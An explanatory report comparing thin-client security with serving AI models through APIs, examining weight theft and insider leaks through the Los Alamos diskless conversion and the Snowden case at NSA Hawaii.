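# Keeping AI model weights on central servers: lessons from thin-client security for weight theft and insider leaks

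## What a thin client is, and how serving a model resembles one

A thin client is a terminal that shows a screen and sends keystrokes while data and programs stay on a server. Companies and government agencies have bought such terminals for decades, partly because they cost little to maintain and partly for security, since a terminal with no files on it gives a thief very little. AI companies now offer their strongest models in a similar way. A customer types a question and a server sends back the answer, but the model stays on the server. The company is mainly protecting the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

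Thin clients have a security record going back to the 1990s, while model weights have hardly any. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted one leak of a leading model and arguably a second. Evidence on how well central servers protect valuable files therefore comes mostly from older systems, and its relevance depends on how closely those systems resemble the serving of a model.

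### Keystrokes out, pictures back

*Analysis of Terminal Server Architectures for Thin Clients*, written by Balmer and Irvine at the US Naval Postgraduate School in 2000, describes a design with three parts: a terminal server, which is a central computer that runs sessions for many people at once; a small program that makes the machine on the desk behave as a terminal; and a protocol that connects the two. When a clerk editing a letter presses a key, the terminal sends the keystroke over the network to the server. The server passes it to the word processor, which is running on the server and has the letter open. The server then works out which part of the screen has changed and sends back a picture of the change, which the terminal draws. When the clerk logs off, the letter is still on the server, and the desk holds little more than a screen and a keyboard.

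People who work outside the building usually connect to the central servers through a gateway, an additional network device that checks them first.

Balmer and Irvine write that "long ago, all clients were thin." Mainframe users typed at terminals with no computing power of their own. Multics, a shared system of that era, was meant to supply computing the way a utility supplies electricity or gas. Cheap personal computers then moved programs and files onto people's desks, which left organisations with thousands of separate machines to repair and update. Balmer and Irvine thought this maintenance burden alone was a compelling reason to reconsider central computing.

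X terminals, which displayed graphical programs running on Unix machines, appeared around 1984. Tim Negris, a marketing executive at the database company Oracle, coined the term "thin client" in 1993. In 1995 the software company Citrix repackaged Microsoft's Windows NT so that several people could use one copy of it over a network, and launched the product together with a terminal from the hardware maker Wyse. Microsoft licensed the technology back and released its own Terminal Server edition of Windows in 1998. It later renamed the feature Terminal Services, then Remote Desktop Services in 2009. Virtual desktops came next, giving each user a whole simulated PC on the server instead of a shared copy of Windows. Microsoft now rents out such desktops from its own data centres.

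### The promise and the early doubts

Makers of thin clients claimed that the design protects data by keeping it off the user's computer. According to Microsoft's *Client security and protection*, a guide for companies running its accounting and business software, only keystrokes, mouse actions and images of the screen cross the network, and the user's computer neither processes nor stores any data. Someone who steals that computer therefore cannot get the company's records from it. Administrators also have fewer machines to patch, because the software runs only on the servers.

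The claim was persuasive when organizations were losing laptops. In September 2006 the US Commerce Department admitted that it had lost more than 1,100 laptops to theft or carelessness in five years, at least 249 of them containing sensitive data. *Vendors Plug Thin Client as Security Elixir* (Hines, 2006) reported that Wyse and Sun Microsystems were presenting their terminals as the answer. The pitch has changed little since, and Microsoft's *Windows 365 Link* (2026) describes a terminal with "no local data, no local apps and no local admin users".

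Some early doubters did not dispute the security of thin clients, but objected that people would lose too much work for the protection they gained. An analyst at Forrester Research told Hines that engineers and consultants need their files on aeroplanes, and that disk encryption would let companies keep their laptops at lower risk. The chief information officer of Silicon Valley Bank agreed and ruled out thin clients as impractical.

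Balmer and Irvine had a more fundamental worry about the server. They were designing a military network where people working at different levels of secrecy would use the same PCs one after another. Data left in a PC's memory or on its disk could pass from a secret session to an ordinary one. Thin clients reduce this risk because the operating system no longer runs at the user's desk and the terminal's memory can be cleared between sessions. So Balmer and Irvine worked through, on paper, seven ways of fitting commercial terminal servers into the network.

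The simplest layout put one terminal server on the network beside the trusted machine that held the files. This was efficient, with fifteen to forty-five users per server, but insecure because all the users' programs ran on the same machine with weak isolation between them. A user cleared for secrets might unknowingly run a malicious program that wrote those secrets somewhere an uncleared user could read them. Malicious code might also exploit a system flaw to read all of the server's memory. The server also wrote fragments of users' work to its own disk. Protecting the network links solved none of these problems, and giving each secrecy level its own server was not enough while the links remained open to eavesdroppers.

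Three of the seven layouts passed. Two used a separate server for each secrecy level and strongly protected the traffic, so each added level required more servers. The third ran all the terminal servers on a single machine under a highly secure program that kept virtual machines apart. Balmer and Irvine called this layout ideal but hypothetical, since no such program was available. They concluded that the options available at the time were impractical for networks with many levels. They were studying military secrecy rules on 1990s Windows software, so their verdict on those products is dated. But moving data off users' desks still gathers it in one place, where its protection is only as good as the controls inside.

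Security testers also found flaws in the terminals themselves. Wyse advertised its devices as being as secure as PCs "or better", and suggested that antivirus software on them might be overkill. *'Secure' Wyse thin clients vulnerable to remote exploit bugs* (2009) reports that the security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed The Register code he had written to take over the terminals remotely, and more code targeting the server that administered them. Wyse's engineers could only use the code to crash the software, but they promised fixes. The Register concluded that the thin-client model "at best merely moves vulnerabilities upstream". NCC Group's *Thin Clients* describes tests of several popular devices. "Out of the box", before an administrator had tightened the settings, they had just as many security problems as desktop software.

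Later findings fit the pattern. Forescout's *Dell Wyse Thin Client Vulnerability* covers two flaws, published in December 2020, that let attackers run malicious code on Wyse terminals and reach files on them. Tomkinson (2021), in *Arbitrary File Read in Dell Wyse Management Suite*, reported a high-risk flaw in the central hub that configures Dell's terminals. Dell itself wrote, in a sales paper for security software, that about 40 per cent of thin clients in use ran a version of Windows, and that a malicious website or USB stick could infect those like any other Windows machine. Researchers found the flaws by looking for them, as they do in most software, and none of these sources records a theft. But an infected terminal poses a risk that a lost one doesn't, because the attacker can wait for somebody to log in.

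Even a legitimate remote session can leave data on the user's own computer. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2011, last updated in 2021) lists the ordinary features that allow this: a shared clipboard, a virtual printer, a USB drive that the session can write to, screenshots, and remnants in memory or on disk. Administrators can switch several of these off, and a true terminal, with no disk to write to, avoids some of the others. But the screen has to stay on, so the user can still photograph or write down anything it shows.

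### One chatbot request

Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Most people and companies reach the strongest models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets them send requests to a program on someone else's computer. A chatbot's web page does the same thing but is easier to use. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-3 model through an API in 2020, saying this would bring in money for research and make it easier to respond to misuse.

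A user types a question into a browser, which sends the text to the AI company. A front-end system there checks the user's account, or the secret key that identifies a paying customer's program, and can refuse anyone who has sent too many requests. It passes the text to an inference server, a machine or group of machines with a copy of the weights loaded in memory. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three English words make about four tokens. The server runs the tokens through the weights to get a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The company may run filters over the question and the answer and log both. The browser receives the answer as text and displays it.

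Nearly every part of this has a counterpart in the clerk's session.

| Thin-client system | Served model |
|---|---|
| Terminal on the desk | Browser, phone app or customer's program |
| Keystrokes and mouse movements | The question, or prompt |
| Gateway that checks remote users | Front end that checks accounts and keys |
| Terminal server running the session | Inference server running the model |
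| Files and programs kept on the server | Weights and the software that runs them |
| Picture of the screen | Text of the answer |
| Server administrators | Engineers and administrators with access to the servers |

The security claim for thin clients also has a counterpart in model serving. OpenAI (2023) told the organisers of a British AI safety summit that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, and that it gave others access through an API so that the weights "remain controlled". If a developer publishes the weights instead, users can run inference on their own machines, as the American telecommunications agency NTIA has pointed out, which keeps their data private and leaves the developer less able to see what they do.

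Serving a model differs from a thin client in at least two ways. The clerk sees the letter that the system protects, but a chatbot user never sees the weights. The weights are also far larger than the answers a user receives. According to RAND, a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A 300-word answer is about two kilobytes of text, so one terabyte equals about 500 million such answers.

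AI model weights are a little less centralised than the word "central" suggests. Training takes place in a few large installations, but as *CloakLM* (2026) describes, companies run inference on rented processors, in shared data centres and in many locations, with the same unchanged weights answering millions of requests. While a laboratory's file server may hold the only working copy of a document, a popular model's weights are on many machines at once, and all of those copies need guarding.

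### What a thief might want, and the ways in

Security engineers call the unauthorised removal of data from a system "exfiltration". The word covers only part of what can go wrong with AI models, because a thief might want any of four things.

1. The weights file. A company cannot recall a stolen copy. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, observed that somebody who has the weights "can pretty much do whatever you want", since the company's monitoring of its API no longer applies. Many safeguards sit in the weights themselves, and a thief could strip them out and pass the altered model around, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).
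2. The use of the model. Here the thief wants inference-time access, the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs without holding its weights. A stolen password or a false name may be enough. The company still runs the model, and can close the account when it notices.
3. The model's abilities. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities, needs a great many answers and no weights.
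4. Knowledge of how the company made the model: its architecture (the structure fixed before training begins), its training methods, its code. The architecture is a far smaller piece of information than the weights, and RAND notes that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". More people also need to know it in order to do their jobs.

An attacker could get in at several points along the path of a session, including the endpoint and the gateway. The endpoint is the user's terminal, laptop or phone, along with any password or key on it. An AI company typically has more than one gateway, since its customers come in through the API and its own staff may log in to internal systems from home.

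The third route is through authorised staff on the server side. An insider is a person with authorised access, such as an employee, contractor or administrator, who misuses it. Most employees can reach only some of the servers, but a privileged user, meaning an administrator or engineer whose account has more access than ordinary accounts, may be able to reach the weights themselves. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers threats from employees and contractors, with screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity. An outsider can use the same route by logging in through the gateway with a stolen administrator password, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that remote misuse of privileged access is much less likely to be detected.

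This division is coarse. RAND's catalogue has 38 attack methods in nine categories, including tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-in. But endpoint, gateway and staff are the points that a thin-client system and a served model have in common, so they are where experience with one might apply to the other. When an organisation moved its files from people's desks to guarded servers, which of these routes did it close, which did it leave open, and what could a thief still steal?

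## Los Alamos moves its classified data off the desktop, 1999 to 2009

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the US government. After a decade of lost and stolen disks, it took the drives out of its staff's classified computers and moved the data to servers in guarded rooms. Congressional hearings, federal audits and the engineers' conference slides describe what the laboratory wanted to stop, what it built and what auditors found afterwards.

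The site was hard to guard. *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes about 2,700 structures spread over 40 square miles. Staff in distant buildings shared classified work and often had to hand it to one another. In 2003 the laboratory was using 87,000 pieces of "accountable" removable media, which were disks, removable hard drives and similar items that it had to track individually.

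### The missing disks

The first case came to light in 1999. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist, had copied classified files from the laboratory's computers onto unmarked disks and taken the disks away. He pleaded guilty to mishandling national security information, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The then energy secretary ordered controls on any computer port that staff could use to copy files. *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, an inquiry into a later theft by the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that the department never wrote this requirement into its security policy.

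In 2000, two hard drives with weapon design information disappeared. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear threats. Orr (2000), in *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data*, reported that the Energy Department's security chief blamed human error rather than espionage. The drives turned up weeks later behind a copying machine, with no fingerprints on them.

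That August, officials discussed a plan to remove disks and drives from classified desktops across the whole weapons complex in under six months, at a cost of $10 million to $15 million. POGO wrote that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, killed the plan. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* quotes a memo from the time in which Peter Stockton, an adviser to the energy secretary, wrote that NNSA officials feared the plan would hurt morale. Stockton later joined POGO, so the two accounts are not independent.

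In May 2004 a new energy secretary revived the idea. In *Security Police Officer Training Competition*, a speech to the department's guards, Abraham (2004) proposed diskless workstations for all classified computing within five years. The remaining media would stay in central locations under a two-man rule, so that nobody could handle them alone. He said that "no insider would be able to transport classified data in electronic form" off the site on physical media.

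Two months later the laboratory could not find two disks from its Weapons Physics Directorate. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004) announced that Abraham had told his deputy to look at speeding up the diskless plan. A week later, Abraham halted work with classified removable media at every site, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). Los Alamos's director had already shut down much of the laboratory, and some areas stayed closed for months. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from $121 million to $370 million.

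Some of these losses may have been clerical. GAO reported that when the laboratory could not account for nine items during a move in November 2003, the department concluded that somebody had probably destroyed them before the move. *The Los Alamos Super Vault Type Room* (Kent, 2008), a set of slides by one of the laboratory's computing staff, lists "lost barcodes" beside lost disks among the decade's events. Diskless desks would help with both problems by leaving fewer disks to steal or miscount.

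They would not help with everything. Nextgov also reported that some employees had spent several months sending classified information in e-mails from unclassified computers.

### A theft from inside a vault

On 17 October 2006, county police answering a call to a home in Los Alamos found classified documents from the laboratory on paper and on a USB thumb drive. A subcontractor's employee had taken them. The chairman of the House Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee said she had simply walked out with papers in her purse and files on the drive. Accounts of the quantity differ. POGO counted 408 documents on three memory sticks and 456 printed pages, while *Congress Investigates LANL Security Breaches*, an advocacy group's report on the subsequent hearing, gives more than 1,588 pages.

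The diskless conversion was still unfinished, and POGO blamed the delay. But the data came from a vault-type room, an alarmed room with controlled entry for classified material, where the employee scanned old weapons documents into an electronic archive. The room also held racks of classified computers. The diskless plan was meant to move data off people's desks and into rooms like this one.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that the room's protections had failed. Nobody had disabled the ports on the computers in the racks, and the racks were unlocked. The employee could also use a classified printer that the job did not require. After a security incident in 2002, the laboratory had bought locking racks but then decided that machines inside vaults did not need them. The inspectors said locked racks would most likely have prevented the theft of the electronic files,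 but they saw the employee's deliberate breach of the rules as the root cause.

Supervision was also thin. The security officer responsible for the room covered a network spread over 22 square miles, seldom visited the room, and did not know about the scanning project. The officer's deputies were also system administrators, so they approved their own work. The inspectors asked the laboratory's organisations how common this was. About 80 per cent replied, and 62 per cent of the people they identified could have been supervising themselves. The federal office overseeing the site had the equivalent of one and a half employees to review the laboratory's computer systems.

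The scanning project had ended in August 2006, two months before the police call. The laboratory had noticed nothing, and the inspectors warned that the full extent of the damage might never be known.

### Terminals outside, everything else inside

The discovery sped up the work. By April 2007 the laboratory had secured the ports on all its classified computers except those of its nuclear emergency teams, according to its director's written answers to Congress, *Responses to Questions from the Honorable Ed Whitfield* (Anastasio, 2007). It also had 2,912 classified computers, down from 3,310 in January. *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2008) gave a deadline of 30 September 2008 for the rest of the conversion. The project had started without extra money. Groups that wanted to keep a disk had to explain why they could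 not give up the computer or move the work elsewhere.

A diskless PC has no drive, but unlike a thin client, it still runs programs in the user's office and needs a full connection to the classified network. In *Classified Medialess Computing in the Applied Physics Division*, a set of slides from the division that designs nuclear weapons, Douglas argued that this left too much risk in the office. Staff had been going door to door disabling ports, sometimes with glue. Douglas wanted to treat every office as hostile territory, put a simple terminal there and move as much of the risk as possible to the server room.

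Douglas also thought that the department's security planning concentrated on the wrong people, namely outside attackers and careless employees. Douglas called the malicious insider "scary" and the malicious system administrator "scarier", because an administrator can get around protections, alter the logs, and behave in ways that would look suspicious in anyone else. Edward Snowden would work as a system administrator at the National Security Agency a few years later. Douglas's answer was to lock the servers in heavy racks inside a vault and require two people to access them, so that a theft would need two conspirators.

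The laboratory put this into practice in a prototype called the Super Vault Type Room, which opened in 2007 in a remodelled room of an existing computing building. Kent compared it to a bank's safety deposit boxes, because each group kept control of its own equipment while professional staff ran the room. The room held the servers, storage and library of removable media. Two people controlled the entrance, and customers came to a window.

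The terminals outside had no drives and started up over the network. An encrypted connection linked them to the vault, and the laboratory designed the network to carry only screen images and keyboard and mouse input. Kent called this a "glove box", after the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle plutonium through built-in gloves. A scientist could create and edit classified files from an office but could not take them out electronically.

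According to Kent, in May 2008 the room held about 75 per cent of the laboratory's accountable media and served about 150 users. A month later GAO, citing laboratory officials, put the share of media at 65 per cent. The prototype was used much more for storage than for computing, since 150 people were only about 4 per cent of those on the classified network. The laboratory planned to add 200 users and, by early 2010, four more such rooms.

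Other groups moved more people with similar designs. In *Medialess Computing*, slides from about the same period, Martinez counted 900 units serving 1,566 users in weapons engineering. Machine controllers were the only classified computers there that still had disks. Each unit was a screen, keyboard and mouse connected to its own computer in a vault, so users did not share a server as they would with most thin clients. Douglas's division chose shared servers and spent $2 million on 600 terminals, more than 100 servers and a new network.

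According to *Testimony of Dr. Michael R. Anastasio* (2008), by September 2008 the laboratory had converted 94 per cent of the classified workstations it had targeted. It had also cut its accountable media from nearly 12,000 items in June 2006 to about 3,900.

### What could still leave through the screen

Kent claimed that the design left a "single threat", that somebody might capture the low-bandwidth data passing through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Douglas similarly expected that data could be stolen from the Applied Physics Division at no more than "video camera" speeds.

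How much protection this gives depends on the size of the secret. A page of plain text is about three kilobytes, so the 1,588 pages reported in the 2006 case would come to about five megabytes. Someone photographing one page from a screen every ten seconds would finish in under four and a half hours. At that pace, photographing a terabyte of text would take more than a century. A leading AI model's weights run to terabytes, so a thief limited to photographing pages could not realistically copy them.

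These sums are rough, because a screen can show more than readable text and a video camera captures far more than one page every ten seconds. Even so, a slow channel gives the defender of a large file time to notice a theft. It protects a short document much less, because a few lines may reveal a weapon's critical dimension, an administrator's password or an AI model's architecture. A user can memorise those lines or photograph the screen, as employees did in some later corporate thefts.

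The claim also applied only to users at terminals, not to the vault's staff and administrators, who had direct access to the data. Nor did it cover every way data could leave. Users could print it, and Douglas counted about one classified network printer for every two offices and planned to improve printing for staff. Some work also required removable media, such as sending data to collaborators elsewhere or moving it between networks at different classification levels. The laboratory could restrict this work to controlled rooms but could not eliminate it.

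The technical barriers were also incomplete. The laboratory's testers found a flaw in the server software that Douglas's division had chosen, and the manufacturer, Sun Microsystems, fixed it within two weeks. They also found that a privileged user could easily defeat the restriction on what people could plug into the terminals. Douglas planned to close that gap with a firewall between the offices and the servers and software to detect unusual behaviour, but both were about a year away. The "video camera" limit was therefore a goal for the finished system, and there is no test of it in Douglas's slides.

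### The audit of the centre

GAO's *Information Security* (2009) is the best public account of the classified network after most of the conversion was done. Between November 2008 and July 2009, GAO auditors examined the network, which had more than 3,900 computers and devices and about 3,800 users. They tested five systems critical to the laboratory's weapons work and found significant weaknesses.

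The laboratory's policy called for one-time passcodes wherever practical, but the laboratory did not always manage passwords securely. A malicious insider might guess a colleague's password and log in as them. Users had more access than their jobs required. The laboratory recorded logins but missed other events, which made it harder to detect or investigate misuse. On the five systems, 176 people had privileged access. All had taken the general annual security course, but the laboratory did not require its system administrators to take specialised training.

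GAO also found that the laboratory did not mark the classification of individual files on the network or keep an inventory of them. As a result, it did not know what kinds of classified information the network held, or how much, and could not tell whether authorised people were misusing it. Staff had tracked the old disks one by one, and an inventory revealed the two missing disks in 2004. That system was clumsy, but the laboratory gave it up when it moved information to the network and did not replace it with a better one.

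Each division also still managed the security of its own systems on the classified network, and the central security office had no power to enforce the laboratory's rules. The laboratory had itself found 104 weaknesses in the five systems but had not yet planned how to fix them. GAO's testers found numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory's own tests had missed.

The severity of these problems is hard to judge from public sources because GAO put the specific examples in a classified report. NNSA generally agreed with the findings but said the laboratory had improved, and GAO did not test the later fixes. GAO acknowledged that the laboratory had taken steps to isolate the network from outsiders, but warned that a "knowledgeable insider" could exploit the remaining weaknesses.

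The gaps were partly due to limited funding. GAO put spending on the classified network at $433 million over fiscal years 2001 to 2008, but about three-quarters of that went on supercomputing. Expanding the network, including the diskless equipment, cost $48 million, less than half the lowest estimate of the cost of the 2004 shutdown. The core security programme for the classified network received $45 million over the eight years. For 2008, the laboratory asked NNSA for $27 million to protect its classified and unclassified networks and received $18 million.

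Kent had labelled the move to the vault "shifted risk" in the slides, and the audit supports that description. Taking drives out of offices removed a simple way to carry data off the site, but it made the laboratory more dependent on passwords, access rights and logs at the centre, where GAO found weaknesses. GAO did not single out the Super Vault Type Room, however, so its findings are not an assessment of that design in particular. It also had no comparable test of the same systems from before the conversion, and some of the faults probably predated it.

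Nobody can say how much theft the conversion to diskless computers prevented. The order to go diskless applied across the department, so no similar laboratory kept its disks and could serve as a comparison. Los Alamos also came under a new contractor in June 2006, began random drug tests for all staff, and raised its random searches from about 10 a day to more than 200. Any of these changes could have deterred a thief even if office computers had kept their drives.

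Counting reported incidents does not settle the matter either. An inventory can reveal a stolen disk but not a copied file, because the original stays in place. The laboratory had incomplete logs and no list of its files, so a drop in reported losses could have meant that people had stopped taking data or that the laboratory had become worse at noticing when they did.

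## Edward Snowden and the half-finished thin-client network at NSA Hawaii

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Their source was Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the agency's site in Hawaii. The NSA, like Los Alamos before it, was replacing desktop computers with thin clients, and Snowden took the documents while the Hawaii site was partway through the change. People have since blamed both the thin clients and the remaining desktops for the theft.

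### Two explanations of the same theft

Early accounts of Snowden's theft blamed the thin clients. In August 2013, unnamed intelligence sources told NBC News that an outdated system had made the theft easy. According to beSpacific's *NBC Reports*, which reproduces part of the story, Snowden's thin client in Hawaii gave him direct access to servers at NSA headquarters in Maryland, 5,000 miles away. He needed only some thumb drives and the will to exploit "a gaping hole in an antiquated security system". NSA could restrict most users to certain types of file, but Snowden was one of about 1,000 system administrators with wider privileges. *As with Manning Leak, Snowden Leak Reveals DOD Doesn't Protect Security* (2013), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, quotes a further passage saying that he could look at any file he wanted and that his actions were "largely unaudited".

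According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), the thin clients were the new system, and the weakness came from desktop hardware that NSA Hawaii had kept in use to save money.

One problem with NBC's version is that an ordinary desktop with a network connection and permission would have let Snowden open a file 5,000 miles away just as well as a thin client. A thin client changes where a copy of the file can end up. NBC's sources were also speaking two months after the first disclosures, while the investigation was still under way.

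The committee had three more years and access to the NSA's forensic work, but its account is second-hand too. Its staff spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's co-workers and supervisors. They did not interview Snowden or the people who had worked with him, to avoid disturbing a future prosecution.

### A desktop that worked like a terminal

Engineers call an ordinary desktop computer a "thick client" because it has its own processor, memory and drive. The hybrid in Hawaii was called "thin-on-thick". Users kept a complete desktop computer but used it only to run a virtual computer, a simulated PC of the kind that colleagues with thin clients were using. Their working environment was therefore much like their colleagues'.

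According to the House Intelligence Committee, NSA chose this setup because it offered some of the benefits of thin clients, such as uniform security policies and easier information sharing, without paying for new terminals. The agency had also recently bought many desktops and wanted to use them.

Snowden asked for a thin-on-thick machine in late August 2012, about six weeks after he began downloading documents in bulk. He needed no special approval, since many people at the site had such machines. The committee concluded that the arrangement "opened up a loophole" and found no evidence that NSA had known of this specific vulnerability.

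Most of the explanation of that loophole is still secret, but the committee's proposed remedies suggest what mattered. One was to physically disable removable media on the workstations of anyone who did not need them for work. The hybrid network gave NSA the software policies of a thin client but not the physical protection of workstations that cannot store a copy.

### The twenty-minute drive

In late March 2013 Snowden left his job as an administrator at the contractor Dell and joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst in an NSA centre that helps to defend military networks. The House Intelligence Committee found that the new job gave him access to more documents, many of which he later removed. But his new desk had no thin-on-thick machine. To get the documents out, he had to return after hours to his old desk, which was a twenty-minute drive away in an NSA building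 he had no reason to visit for his new job.

Snowden's case provides a useful kind of evidence that Los Alamos never produced, because the same person, with the same purpose and more access than before, had two desks and could remove documents from only one of them.

Snowden's return to his old desk does not prove that a true thin client stops users from removing data, because the public version of the report does not specify which kind of machine he had at the new one. It could have been a thin client or a desktop that NSA watched more closely, since the agency logged users' actions on its ordinary networked desktops. Snowden's role had also changed. Lonny Anderson, then NSA's director of technology, said in SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it*, a reprinted Foreign Policy article from 2013, that an administrator could remove data from the network and "a normal user would not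 have been able to". But if the loss of administrator rights had been the only obstacle, driving to the old desk would not have helped unless Snowden's old privileges still worked there. The machine itself most likely made a difference.

It made only a small difference to the outcome, however. Snowden had to spend some evenings going back to his former workplace, but he still took the documents. A site that has converted most of its desks to thin clients is still exposed through any unconverted desk an insider can reach. The trips might also have given him away, since it is odd for an analyst to keep visiting a former workplace at night, but the committee does not record that anyone questioned the visits.

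Without access to such a machine, Snowden would have needed a much slower method, such as photographing pages. The committee put the number of documents at 1.5 million. Photographing just one page of each, at the pace of one page every ten seconds assumed earlier for Los Alamos, would take nearly six months without a break.

Size is much less of an obstacle to stealing data once an insider can write to a removable drive. Motherboard pointed to Hal Martin, another Booz Allen contractor, who was accused of stealing terabytes of NSA data on paper and in digital form. A leading AI model's weights are on the same scale.

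### Gathering the documents

Thin clients offered little protection while Snowden was gathering the files he would later remove. He first saved them in his own storage space on the network, according to the House Intelligence Committee. They were still on NSA's servers, where the thin-client design was supposed to keep them. A thin client can keep files off the computer at a user's desk, but it doesn't control which files the user may open or how many the user may collect.

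Much of the material was open to many people. NPR's *Officials* (2013) reported that the documents sat in a file-sharing area of NSA's internal website, where analysts could read and discuss them. Anyone with the right type of top-secret clearance had access. Access was deliberately broad. US agencies had failed to piece together warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because they did not know what the others knew, and the government had pushed them to share more ever since.

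In a Lawfare interview reported by SBS, Anderson said that "the lion's share" of what Snowden took was available through this clearance, without administrator rights. If so, thousands of employees could have gathered most of the same documents. Anderson replied "I don't know" when White House officials asked in June 2013 whether there was another Snowden.

The House Intelligence Committee found that Snowden also used his administrator rights to search colleagues' personal network drives and copy what was there. He asked several co-workers for their login credentials, which gave him access to information that his own account could not reach. One of them later lost their security clearance and resigned. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* (2013), citing Reuters, reported that he might have duped as many as 25 people, who believed he needed the details for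 his work as an administrator.

That work also gave Snowden cover for copying files. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, and officials told NPR that this included taking especially sensitive documents to a more secure location, where NSA was tagging documents to track who read and shared them. "He was observed [moving documents], but it was his job," one official said. The agency's network alerts looked for abnormal traffic, but heavy traffic was normal for Snowden's account, so his copying did not set them off.

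In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's network drive held far more than most people's and asked him why. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that the colleague pursued the matter.

Better monitoring might have helped. Other government sites had begun installing software to detect insiders who were downloading data without authority, but Firstpost's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013) reports that officials told Reuters the Hawaii site lacked the bandwidth to run it. Even with the software installed, it would, like the curious colleague, have had to tell Snowden's authorised bulk transfers from unauthorised ones made with the same account. An AI company would have similar trouble detecting theft by an engineer whose job includes copying model weights between data centres.

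### Disputed numbers and motives

Nobody outside the government can check how much Snowden took, and the published figures differ widely. NBC's sources said 20,000 documents. The House Intelligence Committee reported 1.5 million, excluding 374,000 blank ones. *The NSA and Snowden*, an article by the computer security specialist Toxen, gives figures of up to 1.7 million copied and up to 200,000 shared with reporters. By August 2016, the press had used less than 0.1 per cent of the committee's total, which would be fewer than 1,500 documents.

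These figures differ partly because some count documents copied, some count documents removed, and others count documents handed over. They also reflect poor records. GBH (2013) cites a December 2013 New York Times report that investigators might never know everything Snowden had extracted, in part because he had covered his tracks.

Snowden and his defenders reject much of the House Intelligence Committee's report. The committee portrayed him as a habitual liar with workplace grievances, denied that he was a whistleblower, and alleged contact with Russian intelligence. The Intercept, whose co-founders Glenn Greenwald and Laura Poitras received the documents from him, reported that Snowden denied the Russian contacts and called the report "rifled with obvious falsehoods". The journalist Barton Gellman also criticised it. The full version contained evidence against claims about Snowden's education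 and an army injury that the committee had made in its earlier summary. The committee's senior members from both parties stood by the findings when they released the full version in December 2016.

This argument is about Snowden's character and motives, and the objections that The Intercept lists do not address the account of the two desks. The lack of objections to it does not confirm the account, because the committee took it from NSA and the supporting detail is still classified.

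### Nobody works alone

NSA responded mainly by making administrators work in pairs. Anderson told NPR that anyone with privileged access was "not going to do anything alone", and that the only places where staff could still use thumb drives were now in areas under two-person control.

A two-person rule can apply to a room, a storage device or a command. For a room, Toxen suggested putting two locks on each server cage and giving the keys to different people. For commands, one administrator would queue a change, and a second, who could not start changes, would have to approve it. Toxen estimated that doubling the number of administrators from 1,000 to 2,000 would add about 1 per cent to the NSA's payroll.

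The rule fails if one person can log in as a colleague and give the second approval, and Snowden had colleagues' credentials. Toxen therefore wanted the system to check a fingerprint as well, against a database that the administrators did not control.

The House Intelligence Committee thought that fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced the losses or stopped Snowden altogether. It named two-person control of transfers to removable media, disabled drives, and automatic detection of people misusing bulk-download tools. The committee had the benefit of hindsight, but the first two measures control the removal of data, which the change of desks had made harder for Snowden, and they do not require anyone to guess an administrator's intentions.

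NSA drew up 40 measures under the name "Secure the Net". Congress directed it to adopt a two-person rule for its most privileged administrators and some of those one tier below. NSA's director, Keith Alexander, also announced a plan to cut the number of system administrators by 90 per cent (The Register, 2013). Anderson later said that NSA had reduced the number of people with privileged access by 30 per cent.

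### How much of it NSA finished

A year after the first disclosures, many of the 40 measures were incomplete. In June 2015 NSA told Congress that it had finished 34 of them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General then visited four sites to audit seven measures that dealt with privileged access. It reported in August 2016 that NSA had fully carried out only two of the seven, which were designing a new system of tiers for administrators and counting its administrators.

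NSA had partly implemented two more measures, two-person access to its data centres and an extra authentication step for administrators. The extra step did not cover all high-risk users. At three of the four sites, the auditors saw unlocked server racks, the same fault that had contributed to the Los Alamos theft ten years earlier.

The other three measures had not worked. NSA did not have technology in place to monitor all its privileged users. It also had not reduced the number of privileged users or of "data transfer agents", the staff allowed to move data on removable media.

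According to the auditors, NSA did not know how many privileged users it had before 2013. It revoked some users' rights, made them reapply, and reported the new total as a reduction, although it could not document the original number. The total then rose steadily. The list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before the breach, so NSA made everyone reapply, called the result a reduction, and approved more agents over the following year. The 30 per cent cut that Anderson announced may have happened, but NSA did not have the records to show it.

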